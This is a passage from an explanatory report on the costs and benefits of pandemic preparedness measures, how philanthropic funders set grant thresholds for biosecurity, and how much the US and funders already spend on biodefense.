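Fan and colleagues estimate the loss in rich countries at a little over 0.3 percent of national income, which is about $90 billion a year for the United States. The table uses that figure for American measures and $500 billion for the worldwide vaccine program. Both figures cover only influenza, which makes the test harder to pass.

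| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the loss it must prevent | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's sequencing system | $100 million | 0.1% | 11% fewer deaths in the first year, in RAND's model of environmental sampling |
| National wastewater network in Shulman and Thornley's package | $12 billion | 13% | The same |
| A $10 mask for every American | $168 million | 0.2% | No estimate |
| Cleaner air in American buildings | $12 billion to $42 billion | 13% to 47% | 30% to 75% less transmission |
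| Vaccine factories for the world, without rent | $7.4 billion | 1.5% | 6.4% of the harm |

(The cost of cleaner air spreads the upgrade over ten years. The cost of the factories is their upkeep plus 4 percent interest on the initial $60 billion.)

The cheap sequencing system, the masks and the vaccine factories pay for themselves with a lot of room for error. The masks do so even though they have almost no everyday benefit, because they are stored until a pandemic comes. The wastewater network narrowly fails to pay for itself, so disease surveillance can't be judged as a single category. Cleaner air may or may not pay for itself on its pandemic benefits alone, so the case for it depends more on the colds and flu it prevents.

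### Stopping outbreaks at their animal source

Bernstein and colleagues argue that governments should try to keep animal viruses from reaching people. They criticize international panels for planning mainly around vaccines, drugs and tests, which help only after people are ill. They propose searching for unknown viruses in wildlife, monitoring people and livestock for infections, policing the wildlife trade and slowing tropical deforestation.

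The estimated total cost is about $20 billion a year, but the listed measures add up to between $22 billion and $31 billion. Closing China's wildlife farms would cost $19 billion, halving deforestation in the places where new diseases tend to emerge $1.5 billion to $9.6 billion, and the remaining measures $1 billion to $2 billion.

They value the 3.3 million expected deaths a year at between $350 billion and $21 trillion, because what people will pay to avoid a death ranges from $107,000 in poor countries to $6.4 million in rich ones. They conclude that the program would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 1 percent. At the lowest valuation this is wrong, because a 1 percent cut would be worth $3.5 billion, less than the program costs. To break even at that valuation, the program would have to remove about 6 percent of the risk, or 47 percent if the 1918 flu is left out. At the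 highest valuation, 0.1 percent would be enough.

An earlier estimate from some of the same researchers was more demanding. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* cites it as showing that a program costing up to $31 billion would have to cut the chance of a pandemic in the next year by about a quarter to pay for itself, counting only economic losses.

The program pays for itself only if it prevents rare, very large pandemics. *Infectious disease and economics* cites a World Bank estimate that six outbreaks of deadly animal diseases between 1997 and 2009 cost an average of $6.7 billion a year. Preventing all six would not have paid for a $20 billion program.

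Nobody has measured how much risk the program would remove. Bell and colleagues cite a review of 305 articles on changes in land use, such as clearing forest for farms. About 57 percent of the articles linked such changes to more infectious disease, 10 percent linked them to less, and 30 percent found mixed effects. Protecting forests also keeps carbon out of the atmosphere, and Bernstein and colleagues think this benefit could be very large. If the carbon benefit covers the cost, forest protection is a no-regret measure even if it never prevents a pandemic.

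### Measures with almost no everyday benefit

Synthesis screening can prevent laboratory accidents, which happened long before AI, but it can't stop a virus from spreading from animals to people. RAND estimates that, for 2027, preventing accidents is worth €1.2 billion to the EU and the screening law costs €420 million. The estimate assumes about a 0.5 percent chance that an accident somewhere in the world causes a large pandemic. The law would break even on accidents alone if that chance were about 0.18 percent.

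But RAND took its probability from a survey about AI. Gryphon Scientific's older estimate for accidents in American research, multiplied by four to cover the whole world, gives a yearly chance of 0.008 to 0.4 percent. The law would pay for itself at the top of that range but fall far short at the bottom, so it isn't clearly a no-regret measure.

Safeguards on AI models can't pass this test at all, since the only risk they remove is the risk that AI adds.

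### Why equipment in daily use may work better in an emergency

Some advocates of clean air think that installing air purifiers and germicidal lamps now would work much better than stockpiling them, as a government would masks. Factories that fill one large order and then lose their customers can't expand quickly in a pandemic. In 2020, manufacturers took many months to meet the demand for N95 masks. If the lamps stayed in storage, few electricians would know how to install them, and people might hesitate to sit under a device they had never seen. Products also improve mostly because people use them and complain, so stored equipment would stay expensive and awkward to use.

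If perhaps a tenth of rooms already had good equipment when a pandemic began, some people would have protection from the first day, and the factories, installers and public trust needed to equip the rest would already exist. The owners of that many rooms won't buy equipment to guard against a distant pandemic, but they might buy it to reduce sick days. On this argument, everyday benefits both offset the cost and raise R, because equipment that people buy for ordinary reasons will already be in place when a pandemic starts.

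This applies less to elastomeric respirators, which few people would wear on an ordinary day and which need no electrician.

### What the no-regret argument leaves out

The measures that are easiest to justify may not stop the worst attacks. Bell and colleagues point out that watching for natural outbreaks does little to prevent laboratory accidents. It does equally little to prevent an attack. Natural pandemics alone justify the cost of vaccine factories, but the factories may be almost useless against a virus designed to evade vaccines. A government that bought only measures that are worth their cost without counting AI risk would never pay for AI safeguards, however large that risk became.

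The usual reply is only that these measures should come first. Masks and clean air also work against engineered viruses, so buying them for ordinary reasons leaves less risk for other measures to address. The government still needs a forecast to decide about safeguards and screening afterwards. If it can't afford everything, it needs the forecast sooner, because a measure that is always worth buying can still be a worse buy than one aimed at catastrophe, as in the comparison of measures A and B.

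A measure can also help against natural outbreaks while making attacks easier. Bernstein and colleagues want scientists in every country to have access to the genomes of newly discovered viruses. That would help vaccine developers, but it could also give more data to an attacker with a capable AI model. The no-regret argument fails for such a measure because the measure's value depends on the AI risk, which the argument was supposed to leave aside.

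A "no regret" program may also do less good than other uses of the same money. Even if Bernstein and colleagues' program prevented all 3.3 million expected deaths, it would cost about $6,000 per life saved, roughly the same as GiveWell's best charities. If it removed 6 percent of the risk, the figure would be about $100,000. Bell and colleagues note that the World Health Organization and the World Bank have proposed spending over $40 billion a year, about $30 billion of it on pandemic preparedness and the rest on preventing animal diseases from spreading to people. The total is more than ten times what the world spends on malaria. Bell and colleagues warn that this spending could cause net harm if natural pandemic risk isn't rising, since it would take money from diseases that kill people every year.

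This objection is serious when the money would otherwise have gone to malaria. It has little force against an employer who buys air purifiers to reduce sick leave. Pandemics also endanger the poor. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of expected deaths from influenza pandemics are in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) calls the risk of death from pandemics exceptionally high, but still advises countries to concentrate on 15 common conditions to reduce early deaths.

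People who want a measure for its protection against catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate its everyday benefits. Some published figures are too generous, whatever the motive. Bernstein and colleagues add $212 billion a year of lost income to the value of lives lost. They treat Fan and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 percent of world income as the income lost in each outbreak, but that estimate is already a yearly average and consists mostly of the value of lives lost. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports a 3-to-1 advantage for prevention over managing pandemics, but this compares their costs, not the harm they would avert. The far-UVC ratios for a normal winter may also be too high.

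Everyday benefits can be measured without forecasting a pandemic. Suppose a school district loses $50 for each day a pupil is absent, and the 25 pupils in a classroom each miss four days a year because of airborne infections. Those absences cost the district $5,000 a year. Four far-UVC lamps, at the same $1,200 a year as in the care-home example, would break even if they prevented 24 percent of the absences. At the 9 percent reduction seen in the Australian care homes, they would save only $450. If they halved absences, as some advocates hope, they would save $2,500. An air purifier that cost $200 a year would need to prevent only 4 percent. A trial in enough classrooms could measure the actual reduction within a few winters.

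## How do philanthropic funders use these calculations?

A foundation that funds protection against an engineered pandemic may never learn whether its money made a difference, but it still has to choose between proposals. More proposals have a benefit-cost ratio above 1 than the foundation can afford to fund. Many foundations therefore use a funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar that they require of a grant.

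### How a bar works in global health

Suppose a funder has $20 million, and three charities could each use $10 million. The first saves one life for every $3,000, the second for every $5,000 and the third for every $8,000. The funder pays for the first two, so its bar is one life per $5,000. If its budget grows to $30 million, it can also pay for the third, and the bar drops to one life per $8,000 even though the third charity is no more cost-effective than before.

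GiveWell also adjusts its funding bar as its budget changes. It compares every program with giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, and as of May 2026 a program has to do at least six times as much good per dollar (GiveWell, 2026). Doubling such a person's consumption for a year costs about $330, so a program at the bar does the same amount of good for about $55. To compare lives saved with incomes raised, GiveWell has to judge how much each matters. It calls its figures "extremely rough" and relies on other evidence, such as a charity's track record, when two estimates are close.

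Research can correct these figures. GiveWell used to take its benchmark from a cash program run by the charity GiveDirectly. It later concluded from new studies that the program does three to four times as much good as it had thought.

Biosecurity funders get almost no feedback on whether their grants prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare that 20 years without one would be likely whether or not they made the grants.

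### Coefficient Giving's published bar

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains how the funder compares grants that improve health with grants that raise incomes. Its unit of benefit is the value of $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. The bar for funding a grant is about 2,000 units per dollar, or about $50 per year of healthy life. The funder values a grant with a 10 percent chance of returning 30,000 units per dollar the same as one certain to return 3,000.

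Several of the earlier biosecurity estimates would not meet this bar. Grilo estimates that preparedness costs about $420 per healthy year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health program costs about $5,000 per life-year if only people now alive count and the risk of extinction is 2 percent. But if future generations count in full, the same program costs between 12.5 cents and $50 per life-year in two of their three models.

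Coefficient Giving doesn't say that it holds biosecurity to the $50 standard. *Cost-Effectiveness* mostly concerns global health. It says that similar principles guide the funder's other work, but it gives no separate bar or model for biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a calculation that supported a grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated a 50 percent chance that the project would establish the scanner as a standard method. They then estimated how many countries would adopt it, how much leaded paint would leave the market and how much credit the project deserved. They arrived at about 6,500 units per dollar and considered this strong enough to make the grant.

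The estimate stayed above the bar with any single input at its pessimistic value. Using pessimistic values for the chance of success, the countries' uptake, the effect on the paint market and the share of credit together would lower it to about 650, a third of the bar.

The other three worked examples concern tuberculosis, fundraising and chickens. A similar calculation for biosecurity would also need the chance of the catastrophe, which would be much less certain than the amount of harm lead does.

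### How the funder has ranked biosecurity grants

In late 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in biosecurity, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The funder's assets had fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and it expected more applicants. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), a post on the movement's online forum by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, explains how the funder set a new standard for grants.

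Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They combined rough estimates of impact with their own intuitions, then divided the list into tiers. Karnofsky also worked out how much the organization could spend each year without running out of money for 20 to 50 years. The organization decided, with what he calls "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 55 percent of the money it had given over the 18 months would have met that standard.

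Karnofsky agreed that in theory a funder should estimate how much each grant does for the long-run future per dollar. He tried this and saw others try, but the results never convinced him enough to depart from his informal judgment. He thought doing it well would take too much time away from finding and assessing grants.

The new bar is "at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4" rather than a number, and outsiders can't apply it because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the list. A reader who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, replied that this made a new biosecurity organization's chances of funding harder to judge than a new global health organization's. Another reader thought a public list would mislead people, who would take one grant's rank as a verdict on a whole organization.

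The 2023 method also didn't compare biosecurity directly with global health. Karnofsky assumed that work aimed at the long-term future would get 30 to 50 percent of the organization's money, and the ranking determined how that share was divided. *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a different ideal, in which the funder moves money between causes until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good.

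Coefficient Giving now makes grant decisions faster. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work writes that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. She mentions grants "clearly above our bar" but doesn't define the bar. She cites rapid progress in AI as one reason for the expansion, but doesn't estimate how much AI has raised the return on biosecurity grants.

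Two staff members have given figures in interviews, though neither figure is a published funding threshold. Andrew Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that he puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1 to 3 percent, with or without AI. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI itself at 30 percent, the AI risk is 10 to 30 times larger. To do as much good as a dollar spent on reducing AI risk, a dollar spent on biosecurity would then have to remove 10 to 30 times as large a share of the risk it targets. Snyder-Beattie thinks this is possible, because fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst biological scenarios and he sees practical ways to reduce the risk.

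The other figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated that research to speed up the response to new pathogens would cost $200 trillion per "world saved", or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. (Existential risk is the risk of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Cotra considered the estimate a conservative floor and a sign that the organization could spend very large sums on the long-term future if it had to.

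### Ten ways to set a bar

SoGive, which advises large donors, once asked the forecaster Nuño Sempere how to set a bar for grants against existential risk. Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) appeared on the forum in July, several years after he wrote it. He assesses ten methods:

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? | Main difficulty or advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
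| Randomized trials | Impossible | No | Nobody can rerun history without the grant |
| Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed | Even more impossible | No | They require many alternative histories |
| Natural experiments, such as comparing people just above and below a fellowship's cutoff | Unlikely | No | Most projects have too few cases |
| Direct estimates of the risk removed | With effort | Maybe | Very speculative, but any two grants become comparable |
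| Asking people how much they value projects relative to one another | Yes | Maybe | Slow, and the reasoning is hard to see |
| Counting intermediate results, such as research papers or contacts with policymakers | Yes | Yes | Someone must decide how many papers equal one contact |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes | They settle the clearest cases |
| Copying other funders' bars | Yes | Not really | Other funders have their own beliefs and constraints |
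| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation | It depends on the expert's judgment |
| Scoring grants on a checklist | Yes | No | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value |

Open Philanthropy's 2023 ranking combined several of these, mainly expert intuition and comparisons between projects.

Sempere thinks funders often confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what they should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500. Similarly, saving the world may be worth trillions, but a funder with a fixed budget should look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. He thinks this confusion has inflated valuations of projects meant to protect the long-term future.

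### What should a cut of 0.01 percentage points cost?

The confusion helps explain the answers to a question on the forum in 2021. A researcher who writes as Linch asked how much the movement should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Sempere collects the main answers along with estimates from elsewhere:

| Source | Price of 0.01 points | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about available grants |
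| Rethink Priorities | $130 million to $330 million | An illustration in which $8 billion to $20 billion removes 0.6 points |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | 7 billion people at $5,000 per life |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Research on faster responses to pathogens |
| Sempere, in 2021 | At least $70 billion | Khorton's method plus future people, discounted at 5% a year |

(Sempere gives the Rethink Priorities figure as $1.6 million to $4 million, but $8 billion divided by 60 is about $133 million.)

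The highest price is 700 times the lowest. Khorton's and Sempere's prices are for someone deciding whether to give to global health instead, while Linch's is closer to what a funder might have to pay. Linch was comfortable funding anything that reliably cost about $100 million per 0.01 points, leaned against paying $1 billion and opposed paying much more than $10 billion. He later worried that people would base large decisions on numbers he had produced casually. At least one person had already used them to price many of the movement's other activities.

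Sempere then proposes three thresholds. The strictest is the total money available against existential risk, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, divided by a total risk of 7 to 30 percent. This averages $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk. If funders could eliminate all the risk at that price, they should gladly do so, so they should welcome any grant that reduces risk for less. The budget figure is several years old, and a larger budget would raise the threshold.

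He bases his loosest threshold on an imagined project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminates a threat otherwise certain to end humanity. That project would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk removed, and he would reject anything more expensive.

He places technical research on AI safety, which a funder could support instead, between the two. He estimates its price from what the whole field has cost and how much risk it may have removed. The median is $27 million per 0.01 points, but the mean is $94 billion because in some simulations the field has removed almost no risk. Averaging the risk reduction per dollar across the same simulations implies a price of about $7 million. That figure is more useful for a funder who wants to maximize expected benefit, and it is close to the strictest threshold. SoGive expressed doubts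 about all four of the model's inputs in a note it added to the review.

These thresholds can be applied to Snyder-Beattie's idea of buying 30 million respirators for essential workers at a cost of $300 million:

| Threshold | Cut in extinction risk the masks must achieve | As a share of a 1% to 3% biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | 0.56 points | 19% to 56% |
| $27 million | 0.11 points | 4% to 11% |
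| $3 billion | 0.001 points | 0.03% to 0.1% |

The masks easily pass the loosest test and could plausibly pass the middle one, although they last only 20 years and Snyder-Beattie's estimate covers a lifetime. Forecasters in the existential risk tournament put the chance of extinction from disease by 2100 at 0.012 percent. On that forecast, even masks that removed the whole risk would cost $250 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed and fail the first two tests.

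Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion health program fails all three. If it removed 1 percent of a 3 percent risk, it would cost about $83 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, though only 8 cents per life-year if all future generations are counted. A philanthropist who wants to prevent extinction should look for something cheaper, but a government might still want the program because it would also reduce ordinary disease.

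### When funders rely on each other

Few donors have the staff to make all these estimates themselves. In January 2024 SoGive interviewed SecureBio, which sequences wastewater, after seeing that Founders Pledge recommended it (*Call notes with SecureBio*). Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has also assessed germicidal light. Starting from another adviser's recommendation saves time, but Sempere warns that if funders all defer to one another, each may turn down a good project because it assumes the others know something bad about it.

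Legislators can use the RAND study that Sentinel Bio commissioned to decide whether to pass a DNA screening law, but it doesn't show how much a grant to campaign for one would achieve. To estimate that, Sentinel Bio would also need to know how much the grant would raise the chance of the law passing. If a $1 million campaign raised that chance by 1 percentage point, and the law's net benefit were €3.5 billion a year, the grant would be worth about €35 million for each year by which it brought the law forward.

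### Are the numbers worth having?

Coefficient Giving argues that calculations force its staff to confront difficult trade-offs and make their reasoning clearer. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind the Rethink Priorities figure, but not why a grant ended up in tier 5 instead of tier 4.

Critics object that an estimate can look far more certain than it is, and funders partly agree. GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally, and Karnofsky didn't trust such estimates enough to change his decisions. A podcast episode with Cotra (Clearer Thinking, 2022) raised the question of whether effective altruists miss important features of the world because they try to quantify everything. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that models can undervalue basic research and policy work, whose results are hard to measure.

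Funders who rely on these calculations can also end up favoring the most speculative dangers. A one-in-a-million chance of returning 3 billion units per dollar has the same expected value as a certain return of 3,000, but nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Funders can use Sempere's loosest threshold to reject projects whose own figures show a tiny effect for the money, but not to detect when a project's supporters have overstated its effect.

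Some numbers are also derived from the decisions they seem to justify. Linch arrived at his lowest price partly by working backward from a project that people had recently come to consider worth funding. Another person who answered his question assumed that certain grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, then calculated the price this implied, though he himself called this the wrong method. Funders can use a funding threshold derived from past grants to keep new decisions consistent with old ones, but not to check whether the old ones were right.

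Forecasts made before a grant are harder to adjust afterwards to justify the decision. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) lists topics that Open Philanthropy asked its program officers to consider, including cost-effectiveness and predictions about how the grant will turn out. A biosecurity funder could predict whether a mask will reach its target price or a screening bill will pass, and check the result within a few years. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to trust the funder's judgment about what grantees can achieve, but not its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

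## How much is spent already, and does the next dollar buy less?

A funder also needs to know how much others already spend. If others have funded the best opportunities, the next dollar will buy less protection than the average dollar did. Existing spending is hard to add up because every published total includes different things.

### Three layers of spending

The broadest category is health security, which includes everyday disease control as well as emergency preparation. Biodefense is the part that protects against biological threats, including natural ones. Only a small part of biodefense deals specifically with catastrophic or engineered pandemics.

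The almost $13 billion that Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported for the United States in 2017 belongs to the widest layer. The highest recent figure is $30.3 billion a year, before the cuts that President Trump proposed for fiscal year 2026. It comes from Friedrichs (2026), in *American Biodefense*, the report of a CSIS working group. The working group calls all of this biodefense, but the White House budget office counted only $12.1 billion for 2022 in its *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (OMB, 2023). Spending is unlikely to have grown by 150 percent in four years, so the definitions must differ.

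The total for civilian medical countermeasures alone is $6.7 billion for 2025, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The budget comes from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that coordinates this work and runs the national stockpile.

| Total | Amount per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
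| Friedrichs, before the 2026 cuts | $30.3 billion | Biodefense in the broadest sense, across departments |
| OMB, 2022 | $12.1 billion | Biodefense at 16 departments and agencies, without emergency COVID-19 money or classified programs |
| ASPR, 2025 | $6.7 billion | Civilian countermeasures, including those for chemical and nuclear threats, but no military programs |

Adding these rows would count the same money several times. The $6.7 billion includes $2.9 billion at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's infectious disease institute spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on biodefense and emerging infections, according to Infection Control Today (2026). Much of that money probably funds the same research as the $2.9 billion.

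The totals also include agencies' estimates of how much to count from programs that did biodefense along with other work. Agencies split money that served several purposes equally among those purposes, and left $2.9 billion of the $11.3 billion requested for 2023 uncategorized. OMB says that prevention got 6 percent of the request, but the $264 million its table lists for prevention is 2.3 percent.

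Whether spending is falling depends on what is counted. Friedrichs reports that the president's 2026 request would cut biodefense by $3.4 billion, or 11 percent. In ASPR's narrower total, the same request leaves spending at $6.7 billion, because a 23 percent increase at NIH offsets cuts elsewhere. Congress must also approve a request before it becomes a budget. Congressional Research Service (2026) describes core CDC funding as roughly flat since 2023, with a slight decrease in 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $3.3 billion for ASPR, $355 million less than in 2026, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

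European figures are older and no easier to compare. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy put the government's spending in this area at about £1.5 billion a year. The EU set aside €6 billion for its health emergency authority, HERA, for 2022 to 2027.

Philanthropists pay for much of the narrowest layer of spending. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) says its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026, mainly to work against engineered threats. That is less than 1 percent of OMB's total for 2022.

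The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. It owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion but gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, promises at least $1 billion for all its programs over the next year, some of it toward an earlier commitment of $25 billion. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Biosecurity is one of that program's four areas, but he doesn't give its share. These sums overlap, so adding $130 million, $1 billion and $25 billion would count some grants three times.

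Other grants are much smaller. The Hewlett Foundation is paying $3.4 million for a study of how well AI test scores track real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects sharing a little over $5 million, only some of which concern biology. Philanthropic spending on engineered pandemics is therefore probably between $100 million and $300 million a year. Total spending is higher, because this estimate excludes government spending on the same threats and AI companies' spending on safeguards.

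### A model of diminishing returns

A common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that the risk removed grows with the logarithm of spending:

share of risk removed = k × ln(S / S₀)

S is yearly spending, S₀ is the level at which spending starts to have an effect, and k measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. The next dollar reduces the risk by k/S, so it has a tenth as much effect at $10 billion a year as at $1 billion. Each doubling of spending reduces the risk by the same amount.

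Suppose each doubling of the budget removes 5 percent of the original risk. Adding $1 billion to a $1 billion budget removes 5 percent, but a $10 billion budget needs another $10 billion to do the same. An 11 percent cut adds back about a sixth of the risk that a doubling removes, or a little under 1 percent of the original risk.

The model also gives an ideal budget. If the expected loss without protection is E dollars a year, the next dollar avoids E × k/S of it. A government should spend more until this falls to one dollar, which happens when S = k × E. With 5 percent per doubling, k is about 0.072, so an expected loss of $100 billion a year justifies spending $7.2 billion. If AI doubles the expected loss, the ideal budget doubles. If AI also makes defenses half as effective, k halves and the ideal budget is the same as it was without AI.

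This model's results depend heavily on which layer of spending S measures. If the same curve applied to both, a dollar added to $100 million of work on engineered pandemics would buy 120 times as much as a dollar added to $12 billion of biodefense. But the curves may differ, since engineered pandemics could be harder to prevent. Some general biodefense, such as vaccine factories, also protects against engineered pandemics, so the amount already spent on them is effectively higher than $100 million.

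### Does real spending follow this curve?

In Glennerster and colleagues' model of new vaccine factories, roughly doubling the added capacity twice raises the net gain by the same amount each time. Going from 12 billion to 24 billion courses a year adds $201 billion, and going from 24 billion to 45 billion adds another $201 billion.

The warning time from metagenomic surveillance grows logarithmically with the amount of sequencing. A site that doubles its sequencing can detect a virus when half as many people carry it. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, this gives about five more days of warning, however much the site sequenced before.

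But lives saved level off faster than days gained. In the earlier outbreak example, each extra five days saved half as many people as the previous five. If cost is proportional to the number of reads, then at ten times the spending, the next dollar saves about a hundredth as many lives, not a tenth. The benefit of cleaner air levels off similarly.

These curves come from models of single measures, so they are weak evidence about a whole national budget. Nobody has measured how such a budget affects the risk.

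A smooth curve also assumes that governments buy the most cost-effective protection first. They may not, because Congress, agencies and contractors all influence what gets money, and a program can survive for years after something better becomes available. Friedrichs recommends shutting down BioWatch, a detection system that dates from the 2001 anthrax attacks and was last updated in 2011. If such old programs take up much of the budget, the next dollar could buy more protection than the average dollar did.

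Federal health agencies want $53.5 billion for countermeasures from 2027 to 2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. They want about $20 billion for 2027 alone, three times the current level. In the logarithmic model, tripling the budget reduces risk by only about 1.6 times as much as doubling it. ASPR says the agencies estimated their needs without considering competing priorities, so the $33.5 billion gap doesn't show that the extra money would be well spent.

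### When early dollars buy little

Some measures do almost nothing until spending passes a threshold. Synthesis screening may need to cover about 80 percent of sellers before it reduces the risk of attacks much. Stockpiles can have thresholds too. If a power station needs 80 workers to run, masks for only 40 may protect those workers but won't keep the station running. Fixed costs also create thresholds, since a vaccine factory can't produce any vaccine until it is built.

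When a measure needs a minimum budget to work, the return on the next dollar rises before it falls. Suppose a program needs $300 million to work and would then bring $3 billion in benefits. If it already has $250 million, another $50 million secures the full benefit. If it has only $100 million, another $50 million achieves nothing unless other funders provide the remaining $150 million. A funder who can't tell whether they will should estimate how much the grant raises the chance of full funding. If it raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the expected benefit is $300 million, six times the grant.

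Underfunding the national stockpile can waste money already spent on developing drugs and vaccines. The government pays companies to develop these products, which have few ordinary customers, and by March 2026 this had led to 110 approvals, licenses and clearances. If the stockpile can't afford to keep buying a product, manufacturers may stop making it, and ASPR warns that the government would lose both the product and the money it spent on development. Replenishing 13 such products would cost $2.8 billion from 2025 to 2029, according to ASPR's table, but its text gives $854 million for moving products into the stockpile and replenishing them.

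Stockpiled products also expire. A government that spends the same amount every year may only be replacing old doses, so the risk stays the same instead of falling each year.

### Limits that money doesn't remove quickly

Money can't immediately produce experienced people. Snyder-Beattie estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst biological scenarios, which would put Coefficient Giving's budget alone at more than $1 million per person. Much of that budget pays for other things, such as equipment and advocacy, but a sudden increase could still leave funders competing for the same few experts. Coefficient Giving is trying to enlarge the pool through fellowships, training and grants for people changing careers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants more people who understand both AI and biodefense, and calls the United States "woefully underinvested" in evaluating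 AI's biological risks.

A field short of good staff can still produce many proposals. When OpenAI offered grants for making AI beneficial, it chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applications, and one of the grants was for a system to share warnings about AI and biological threats, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. It is unclear how many of the rejected applications deserved funding.

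Budget cuts can do lasting damage if experienced staff leave, because any later increase must first pay to hire and train replacements. Daniel Gerstein, a former Department of Homeland Security official quoted by Leader's Edge (2025), expects recent cuts to science and health agencies to weaken preparations for natural outbreaks and attacks.

Political attention may be scarcer still. According to Friedrichs, every administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out. Money often arrives only after a disaster. The Congressional Research Service notes that large emergency appropriations for COVID-19 brought only short-term increases in public health capacity. The Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, and Shulman and Thornley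 extended that plan to ten years for their package. Better coordination might cost little by comparison. The CSIS working group wants a White House office with authority over biodefense budgets, and says that no single agency oversees biological research laboratories.

### Does philanthropy replace public money or attract it?

Philanthropists can't replace a large cut in public spending. The $3.4 billion cut proposed for 2026 is more than 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on biosecurity this year. Philanthropists can still influence what governments buy, for better or worse.

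Coefficient Giving has supported an organization that works on mask stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers, and is interested in funding campaigns for governments to build such stockpiles. A private stockpile might convince officials that the idea is practical, or that they needn't pay for it themselves. If there were a 40 percent chance that the government would otherwise buy the same masks, a $100 million donation would add only $60 million worth of masks on average. The other $40 million isn't necessarily wasted, because the government could spend the money it saves on something else.

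A campaign could have the opposite effect. If $5 million of advocacy raised the chance of a $3.35 billion national stockpile by 2 percentage points, it would attract $67 million of public money on average, 13 times its cost. But taxpayers would pay that $67 million, so the social benefit per dollar should be calculated using $72 million, not $5 million. The benefit would also be smaller if the government took the money from other biodefense programs. There is little evidence on how often either effect happens in biosecurity.

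### How much better are the best measures?

Diminishing returns matter less if a funder can find measures that are much better than average. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best measurable interventions within a field are usually about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. He expects that including interventions whose effects can't be measured in advance would increase the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges gives a combined factor of about 25.

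In the logarithmic model, a measure ten times as cost-effective as the average would offset the diminishing returns from a tenfold increase in spending, as long as it still had room for more funding. But Todd's analysis didn't cover biosecurity, where cost-effectiveness could vary more or less between measures. Much of his evidence concerns interventions that researchers can test, unlike most protection against catastrophes.

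A multiple of the average is also meaningless if the average is negative. One critic thinks many biosecurity projects, probably including the median one, have made people less safe. Research on dangerous pathogens can cause accidents or give attackers knowledge. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory. If harmful projects are common, stopping some could be the cheapest way to reduce risk, but a model in which more spending always makes people safer can't include that option.
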